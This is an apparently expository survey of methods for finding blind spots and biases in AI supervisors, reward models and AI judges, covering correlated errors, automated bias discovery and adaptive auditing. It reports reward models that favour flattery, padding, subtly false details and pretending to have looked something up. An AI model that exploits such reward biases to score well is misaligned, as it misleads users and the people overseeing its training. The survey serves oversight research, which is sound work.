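Confident learning, a method developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, uses a model's confidence to find individual wrong labels. It splits the data into parts and predicts class probabilities for each part with a model trained on the others. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labeled with it, and uses this average as the class's threshold. An example counts as probably mislabeled if its probability for a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold.

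Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and a blind spot violates this assumption. In the previous section's world A, the supervisor approved 90% of the answers in the region, so a model trained on its labels would give each of those answers about a 90% chance of being correct. If the threshold for "correct" were 85%, the method would flag the 30 rightful rejections and none of the 240 wrongful approvals.

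A language model with its own knowledge of the subject doesn't need to learn from the suspicious labels. In 2024, Nahum and colleagues used several language models to flag possible errors in existing text datasets and found a substantial number of wrong labels.

### Checking a supervisor against itself

Consistency checks need only one supervisor. They use pairs of questions whose answers must be related, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, an AI judge that compares two responses should pick the same winner when their order is swapped.

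Such checks give a lower bound on the error rate. If a supervisor contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs in some region, at least one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so its average error rate across all the pairs is at least 15%. A developer could also treat the contradictions as errors and cluster them, which would be a form of slice discovery without trusted labels.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested this idea on tasks where the truth is hard to establish. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. Later work by Paleka and colleagues applied similar checks to language models that forecast events. Once the outcomes were known, models with more consistent forecasts also tended to prove more accurate.

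But a consistent mistake, like the leap-year error in the previous section, passes every consistency check. Burns and colleagues trained students to give the same prediction when a question was rephrased, and found no improvement on the tasks they tried.

### How often models make the same mistakes

All these methods weaken when supervisors share errors, and language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

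| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, which suggests that shared origins also contribute. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers know of no public link between them.

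More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes a stronger AI judge less useful as a second opinion, which is how some searches for named biases use one. If the first judge is also a good model, the two are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge marked another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, another model is right on 70%, and both are right on 65%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge will accept that 9% as well as the 65% and score the model at 74%, four points too high. In the experiments, judges generally overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.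 They underrated models that were more accurate, because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

With yes-or-no verdicts, two judges that are both wrong always agree. What matters then is how often they are wrong on the same cases. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if they erred independently. Two independent judges with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so the expected share is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, then k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Both judges are then wrong on 5.5% of cases, so more than half of each judge's errors cause no disagreement.

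The researchers' measure, CAPA, also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to their answers and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They used it to compare 130 models, grouped by accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The tested models are now old, but if the trend has continued, disagreement between today's best models reveals a smaller share of their errors than it did for the tested models.

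AI judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and the pattern held for every judge after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that to prove similarity raises scores, researchers would need to make models less similar without making them less capable.

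### Biases with a common origin

Reward models can share a bias because developers build them from the same language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma, two families of openly available language models. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

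The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two families on identical preference data. The gap between the families was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 preferences it stopped narrowing roughly a third of the way through. With about 100,000 preferences, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

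There is no correct answer to whether freedom is greater than love, so the study doesn't measure errors. But it shows why training two reward models on different preference data may not make them independent. If both start from Gemma, they could share Gemma's leanings and therefore agree. Comparing a model based on Gemma with one based on Llama would expose this difference, but not any bias that both families share.

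Bowkis and colleagues make a broader argument about using AI agents to gather evidence on whether a new AI system is safe. The agents may share weights, training data and reward models, the people who review their work share human biases, and all the studies may rest on the same assumptions. Ten studies that reach the same conclusion may therefore provide much less evidence than they seem to.

Suppose each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing a fault. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all depend on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all miss the fault, the overall chance is at least 5%.

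Measuring how often each pair of judges errs together may miss part of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can have dependencies that don't show up in any single pair, and that these can change suddenly as models learn new behavior. Even the pairwise measurement needs an outside standard. Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to calibrate the error estimates for every pair of judge and model, which would return the developer to situation A.

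## Can a language model name the biases of a reward model or an AI judge?

Most work on biased reward models and AI judges starts from a list of biases that someone has already thought of. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects reward models for seven attributes of an answer: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines several kinds of bias in five reward models, mainly on questions with known answers, so it can relate each bias to accuracy.

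Newer methods have a language model list possible biases. The model can read many scored answers and suggest what the high-scoring ones have in common. Its suggestions are already in words, so nobody has to work out what a cluster means. But a reward model may be right to favor a feature, so each method needs some stand-in for the correct judgment to tell whether the preference is a bias. The choice of stand-in limits which biases the method can find.

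### Comparing a reward model with a stronger judge

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for attributes that a reward model rewards and a stronger AI judge dislikes. An attribute is any feature of an answer that one can describe in words. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide, and language models generate user prompts for each.
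2. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model sees several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. The researchers reversed the scores and asked about the low-scoring answers, so that the model would look for flaws. They didn't mention biases in reward models, because the model might then have repeated the known ones.
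4. After merging duplicates, which leaves about 64 candidates per topic, another model adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
5. The reward model and the judge each compare the answers with and without the attribute.
6. The program keeps the candidates with the best combination of high reward and low approval from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and the program tests these on another sample of prompts. The search runs for five rounds.
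7. The surviving candidates face held-out prompts and rewriting models from three companies. Both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't find undesirable.

Step 5 uses two measures. For an attribute A,

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

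J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A, counting a tie as one half

A is a bias of the reward model if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose we add some attribute to four answers:

| Pair | Reward without A | Reward with A | Difference | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | without A |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | without A |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 | tie |
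| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | without A |

Here R(A) = 0.75 and J(A) = 0.125, so A would count as a bias. R(A) measures how much the attribute raises the score on average, so a few large differences can dominate it. Neither number is an error rate, and the reward model contradicts the judge on only two of the four pairs.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Seven of the 20 topics produced a total of 17 candidate biases, including ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" and pretending to have looked something up. On unseen test prompts, and with a stricter significance test, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge. This second round of validation was worthwhile because it removed seven candidates that had passed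 the first.

The researchers were most surprised that the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. This attribute descended from a different one:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | The same word written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word | +0.41 | 0.03 |

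The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two attributes, so a search that kept only attributes that raised the score from the start would have dropped this line of attributes. The line also began by chance, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The researchers tested triple spaces on their other topics and found the same bias in most, but not all, of the conversational ones.

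One experiment tested whether repeated variation helps in general by comparing three searches that each tried 320 attributes. The search with the most rounds did best and the one with a single round did worst, but each search ran only once.

An attribute can also be narrower than the real bias, whereas the usual danger with clustering is a description that covers too many cases. For questions about invented events, the attribute the search found was an unsourced "brief quotation attributed to a named official". The researchers suspected a broader bias and wrote their own attribute, subtly false details about the event. The reward model favored answers with such details by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs.

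Some preferences appeared only for certain requests. Of seven formatting features, the reward model favored only bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but it also favored lists when users asked for how-to guides. Searching one topic at a time can reveal such local biases, but the topics come from a handwritten list, so the search may miss a blind spot in a subject that isn't on it.

### Biases that the search would miss

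Wang and colleagues tested how well the language model proposes attributes in step 3 by planting three biases: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and random noise to all rewards. The language model could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The share of answers with the attribute mattered more than the noise, and the language model often failed when almost none or almost all of the answers had it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

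Later rounds can partly make up for this. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, did not appear in any of the sampled answers the researchers checked. But a variation needs a related attribute to start from. If a reward model overrates faulty programs that handle dates, and no sampled program handles dates, nothing would lead the search to that bias. Nobody has measured what share of planted biases the full search finds.

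The method treats the judge's verdicts as the truth, and the researchers also check the final list. If Claude shares a bias with the reward model, J(A) will not fall below 0.5 and the program will discard the attribute. The risk is greatest when both come from the same base model, because Christian and colleagues found that the leanings they had measured in reward models were already present in the base models' word probabilities. Skywork-V2-8B comes from Llama and not from Claude, which helps, but the evidence in the previous section shows that models from different developers can still share errors.

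What counts as a bias can also depend on the judge's preferences. One of the 17 candidates was the advice that believers in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. The judge preferred responses without it and the researchers kept it on their list, but other people might consider it good advice.

### Using questions with right answers

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on a judge's opinion. It looks for biases in AI judges and confirms them on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is objectively correct.

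BiasScope starts with seven known biases. A larger language model, the teacher, picks one at random and rewrites the worse answer in a pair to exploit that bias, for example by making the answer longer. The judge under test then compares the two answers and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong answer, the program prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth, because a longer explanation may reveal more of what influenced it. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges duplicates.

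To test a new bias, the teacher works it into every wrong answer in JudgeBench. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the bias joins the library and helps generate further mistakes in the next round. The program runs for at most four rounds.

The researchers tested seven small open models, since running the whole process on commercial ones would have been too expensive:

| Judge | Biases confirmed | Error rate, original pairs | Average error rate with a confirmed bias added |
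|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average rise was 6.9 percentage points, which brought most of these judges close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new biases included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

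The number of biases is less convincing than the rise in errors. A candidate counts as a bias if it raises the error rate by any amount, with no significance test. Almost any disturbance pushes a judge that is usually right toward guessing, so some of the confirmed biases may be noise. The researchers checked that longer answers and accidentally changed conclusions don't explain the overall effect. Wang and colleagues' stricter rule leaves far fewer biases, but each is more likely to be real.

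Objective labels are the most reliable ground truth that any of these methods uses. A bias that the teacher shares with the judge can still pass the test, but the teacher has to identify it first. The teacher was a Qwen model, like four of the seven judges, so it may fail to flag reasoning that resembles its own.

The labels also restrict the method to questions that have a right answer. A judge that favors flattery when users ask for personal advice would not show this on JudgeBench unless flattery also swayed it on mathematics and code. Because the teacher rewrites only wrong answers, the test is better at finding features that a judge overrates than features it unfairly penalizes. If a judge marks down correct answers for expressing uncertainty, adding uncertainty to the wrong answers would reduce its mistakes, so the program would reject that bias.

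### Where a reward model contradicts people

A language model's explanation of a reward model's choice can sound right and still be false. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to give explanations that pass a test. The language model reads two answers and names features, or "mechanisms", that might explain why the reward model scored one higher.

Another model then edits both answers to test the mechanism. It adds the mechanism to the lower-scoring answer, whose reward should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, whose reward should fall. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then trains on 4,000 further pairs to prefer mechanisms that passed both tests over ones that did not.

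The table shows how often mechanisms passed both edits for three reward models. Contrastive Explanations is an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer (4B), imitation only | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer (4B), fully trained | 48% | 41% | 43% |

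If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both tests, and the fixed list did no better. Even the trained explainer failed more often than it succeeded, which is a good reason to test a language model's account of a reward model by experiment before trusting it.

A mechanism that passes is still only a preference. Among the general preferences the researchers found in RM-Mistral were answering directly and breaking a procedure into steps, both of which are usually good. To find biases, they took 50 pairs and kept a mechanism only if it passed both edits and the reward model had contradicted the human preference on that pair. Another language model combined the results into six biases:

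- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context back to them
- broadening the scope beyond what the user asked
- sounding decisive
- adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges

A useful reward model agrees with people more often than not, so the six biases must come from a small sample made up of only some of the 50 pairs.

He and colleagues then wrote these features into answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. RM-Mistral's accuracy on a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training. The targeted data had a larger advantage on a second benchmark, which tests for judging biases. It raised accuracy there from 69.0% to 74.5%, while the ordinary data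 raised it to 70.1%. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

The method treats human preference as the truth, so it can't find a mistake that people make too. If both the reward model and the annotators overrate polished language, they agree, and the filter removes the pair. This gap is serious because a reward model learns from people, and its worst blind spots may be biases it learned accurately from them. The method could also list a sound preference as a bias if an annotator chose carelessly and the reward model was right.

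### Letting the reward model guide the search

The methods so far test ideas that a language model generated after reading existing answers. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses a reward model's own scores to construct new answers that that model misjudges.

To find good answers with low scores, the method trains a language model on the preference data to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the model's most likely next words or word fragments, keeping the text fluent and the reward low. To find bad answers with high scores, it trains a second model on the same data with every preference reversed, and picks words that raise the reward. The reward model fails if it scores a rewritten good answer below the original bad one, or a rewritten bad answer above the original good one.

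Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting a language model to change named attributes. These simpler methods could find overrated bad answers but did poorly at finding underrated good ones. The researchers argue that such failures depend on the particular reward model, so they are hard to guess from outside.

Pathmanathan and Huang then corrected the failures and retrained the reward model on the corrected examples. This increased one of their two datasets, which covers helpful and harmless behavior, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. But they report that robustness to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the retrained model did slightly worse on capital letters. All four disturbances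 are familiar, so the result shows that the added examples help, but it doesn't measure how many unknown failures remain.

REFORM returns examples rather than named biases, so someone would still have to work out what the examples have in common, as with the groups from slice discovery. The researchers present it as a way to find and repair failures, not to explain them.

REFORM assumes that its first model writes good answers and its second writes bad ones, and it uses this assumption as its ground truth. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked the assumption on samples. But both writing models learned from the same preferences as the reward model. If the annotators had favored flattery, the first model would flatter, and REFORM would treat its flattering answers as examples that deserve a higher score. REFORM can find where a reward model departs from its training labels, but when the labels themselves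 are wrong, it is close to situation C. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 are a partial safeguard, with the same weakness as the judge in Wang and colleagues' search.

### Describing what human supervisors prefer

Reward models learn from people, so it makes sense to examine the human labels directly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) compress a set of human choices into a short list of principles. This reverses Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides a model's feedback.

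A language model reads each pair of answers together with the human choice and proposes rules that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program clusters similar rules and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining rule to every pair, choosing an answer or marking the rule as irrelevant. The rules that best reproduce the human choices become the constitution.

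To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 rules from 1,000 human choices, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 choices. The table shows how often people chose the answer a rule favored when the rule was relevant to the pair.

| Rule: select the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| uses a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
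| stays neutral instead of informing | too few pairs | 41% | 58% |

Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and PRISM, which covers controversial topics, point in opposite directions on neutrality.

The standard method also drops any rule relevant to less than 10% of the data, because narrow rules may not generalize. The blind spot in the first section's worked example covers 3% of the answers, so the filter would drop a rule describing it. The researchers searched for biases without the filter, but then had to recognize suspicious rules themselves.

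In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first look for ways in which two answers differ, instead of asking a language model to guess why someone chose one of them. For each pair, they compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. Limiting the number of active features pushes each one toward a single recognizable difference, such as only one answer using emojis.

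A language model names each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. To check the name, another language model uses it to label up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels match its activity. They then estimate how the feature affects people's choices:

P(answer A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in the pair, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If β is positive, people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, even when the answers are equally long.

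The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features they found, with the estimated change in an answer's chance of winning:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
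| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | gives a witty reply instead of advice | +3 |

These features alone predict people's choices about two thirds as well as a trained reward model does, measured by the improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair they were explaining, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method that missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

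The method can only find preferences that the data allow people to express. If both answers in every pair are equally cautious, nobody can show a preference for caution. The preferences it can find therefore depend on how developers generate the answers. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Those in Community Alignment came from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content.

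### When is a preference an error?

Both methods count an explanation as successful if it predicts the human choices, and neither has a separate source of truth for checking those choices. Findeis and colleagues showed the consequence by reversing every label in a set of AlpacaEval preferences, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and running their method again. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time when asked to pick the better answer, but 66% of the time when it followed the constitution the method produced from them. The method successfully described the wrong preferences but gave no sign that they were wrong.

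This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that the same behavior fits many combinations of wishes and mistakes. A person reading the list has to decide which entries are mistakes, and the description alone may mislead them. The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment looks like a political bias, but 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the annotators were probably right to reject these answers. A reward model could still learn from these rejections to penalize sustainability where it matters.

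Other preferences are matters of taste, and calling them wrong would make little sense. Most annotators in that dataset preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, so a listed rule may not be the reason people chose as they did. For example, people might choose long answers because they like length or because long answers contain more useful information, and these two reasons call for different fixes.

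The dislike of refusals was a clearer case. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied. People overwhelmingly chose the other answer. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities hardly changed. The method found the pairs, but the researchers judged the labels wrong based on their own view of safety, which the benchmark shares.

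Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, before they began. Correctness might otherwise have dominated people's choices, and a text embedding probably doesn't capture it. A program with a leap-year error can look almost identical to a correct one, so even if someone ran their method on code, it would probably miss a supervisor who approves such programs.

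## How much trusted checking does it take to expose a blind spot?

An expert who runs a program on a few dates around February 29 will notice a leap-year error that a text embedding would miss. Trusted checks like this are the surest way to expose a blind spot, but they are slow. At half an hour per answer, the 1,000 checks in the worked example would take an expert about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. The expert therefore needs to know how few checks are enough and which answers to check.

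### What a random audit can find

If a region holds a share p of all answers and the expert checks n answers at random, the chance that at least one comes from the region is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The worked example's blind spot holds 3% of the answers, so the chance that 100 checks include at least one answer from it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

But an expert can check answers from a blind spot without noticing the pattern. Only about three of the 100 answers would come from the blind spot, and two or three of those would be errors. The expert would probably find one or two more errors elsewhere, and would have little reason to think any of them were related. With the 1,000 checks in situation A, by contrast, about 24 of roughly 40 errors come from the blind spot.

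The table compares this blind spot with a much smaller one, which holds 0.1% of the answers. The supervisor is wrong 80% of the time in both. The last row is based on a rough guess that an expert needs at least five errors from a region to see a pattern.

| | Region with 3% of answers | Region with 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of touching it in 100 checks | 95% | 10% |
| Errors expected from it in 100 checks | 2.4 | 0.08 |
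| Chance of touching it in 1,000 checks | almost 100% | 63% |
| Errors expected from it in 1,000 checks | 24 | 0.8 |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance of five errors from it | about 380 | about 11,400 |

A blind spot that is 30 times smaller takes 30 times as many checks to expose. Its errors would also be harder to pick out, since 11,400 checks would find about nine of them among roughly 190 other errors. A file of 10,000 answers contains only ten from this blind spot, so checking the whole file would find only about eight such errors.

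*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes the same problem for a company that filters web pages for hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it missed. Those 20,000 pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the filter wrongly flagged.

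### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for the filter's mistakes. They wanted to find "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident but wrong. Checkers are often given the examples the model is least certain about, which skips these cases.

Workers submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for a page that the filter had misclassified, once trusted reviewers confirmed the mistake. The first version failed because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing the filter's classification immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by reporting every classification as wrong. In the final version, the researchers asked for one type of error at a time and paid more when the filter had been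 more confident in its wrong classification.

The researchers compared this with their usual procedure, which samples equally from every level of the filter's confidence. For hate speech, the filter was wrong on 9% of the pages checked under the usual procedure and 27% of those the workers submitted. For adult content, it was wrong on 16% and just over 25%, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

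These errors also had something in common. A new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. The model did poorly on the errors from the usual procedure, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of mistakes.

The percentages somewhat overstate how well the workers did, because workers saw the filter's verdict before submitting and could drop pages it had judged correctly. Attenberg and colleagues did not count the time spent on those pages. However, the workers' time was cheap, and the trusted reviewers only had to check the submitted pages.

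Later projects also used contests. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes CATS4ML, a public challenge in 2020 that rewarded people for finding images that models misclassified. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance by approximating a model's confident predictions with readable rules, then challenging workers to contradict those rules.

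A developer could run the same contest against an AI judge and pay for wrong answers that the judge confidently approves. But contestants must be able to recognize a wrong answer themselves. Most people can recognize hate speech, but few can spot a faulty legal argument. If the supervisor is a crowd of ordinary users, contestants from the same crowd will probably share its blind spots.

### Dividing the checks among groups

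If the developer already has a large set of answers, an algorithm can choose which ones the expert should check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to automate this search. Its method needs only a model's predictions and its confidence in them.

It first divides the confident predictions into groups that a short rule can describe, such as "contains this word and not that one". It favors groups whose members have similar features and confidence scores. Then a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown rewards, chooses which group to check next.

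After one check in every group, the algorithm gives each group a score and picks the highest:

score = share of checks that found an error + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of checks in the group and N is the number in all groups. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm doesn't abandon a group after one or two correct answers. The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of examples. Without these refinements, 30 checks of approved programs might look like this:

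| Group | Checks | Errors | Share | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles dates | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.73 |
| Edits text | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Sorts lists | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The expert checks a date program next. If the expert makes 12 more checks of date programs and again finds errors in two thirds of them, the score for dates falls to 1.31. By then the score for text programs has risen to 1.37, so the expert checks a text program next.

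In one experiment, a model trained on black dogs and on cats of other colors confidently labeled white dogs as cats. The algorithm often chose the groups that contained white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely chose white cats, which the model usually labeled correctly. When it could check 20% of the confident predictions, it beat the other bandit algorithms on three of four datasets and came a close second on the fourth.

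Lakkaraju and colleagues say their method works only if the errors are concentrated in certain regions and the available features can describe those regions. Otherwise, it is no better than random checking. They measured success by the total value of the errors found, not by the number of separate blind spots.

### Looking for different errors

A search that counts errors has little reason to leave a blind spot once it has found one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, show that the best policy for such a bandit returned one photograph after another of similar striped cats near a cage. They reward a search for how well its discoveries represent all the confident predictions:

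U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over all these predictions, and c(x) is the model's confidence in prediction x. The maximum is the similarity between x and the most similar error q found so far.

Suppose the supervisor wrongly approves three answers, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to C. If we ignore confidence, finding A gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0. Finding B next raises the value to only 2.1, while finding C next instead raises it to 2.9. Under a simple count of errors, B and C would be equally useful.

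The algorithm picks the answer to check with the highest expected gain, which is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by how much U would increase if it were. After each check, it updates that chance for the whole cluster. On four datasets, it scored 24% to 46% higher on U than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a similar algorithm that was given the location of every error in advance.

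The bandit was designed for a different goal, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The comparison with the all-knowing algorithm is more useful because it shows how much a search loses without advance knowledge of where to look. The method was weakest on photographs, where it measured similarity by raw pixels. A poor representation can hide a region from this method, as it can from clustering.

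### Adaptive sampling for language models

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applies the same ideas to language models, where every test costs money. It uses 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer service tasks. Each task has an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action).

They use Thompson sampling, a bandit method that keeps a probability distribution over each task's failure rate. Before each run, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by that task's impact score and chooses the task with the highest result. Their version that works best with few runs also predicts failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment. The table shows the failures each method found, weighted by impact, as a percentage of the most that could be found with the same number of runs.

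| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of runs per task | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Mostly the highest impact × observed failure rate | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86% | 90% | 100% |

With 50 runs, equal division used 34% of its budget on tasks that never failed, compared with 2.8% for Thompson sampling. But the simple rule in the middle row gave most of the benefit.

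These figures count every repeated failure of the same task, so they have the weakness that Bansal and Weld criticized. A search could score well by returning to a few tasks that fail often. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn that a task with few runs has not been shown to be safe.

Other methods use earlier errors to find new ones. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) starts from passages that led a model to answer wrongly, tests similar passages next, and drops starting points that don't lead to more errors. The goal of *ProbeLLM* is closer to that of a blind spot audit, because it rewards a search both for finding distinct kinds of failure and for collecting enough examples of each.

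Adaptive sampling helps less when results vary little. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that adaptive sampling needed 43% to 44% fewer model outputs for its estimates on tests of AI agents. But on JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, the model refused nearly every prompt, and adaptive sampling had hardly any advantage over equal sampling. A supervisor that looks equally reliable everywhere except in one tiny region would pose a similar problem, because nothing would guide the search until it found the first error.

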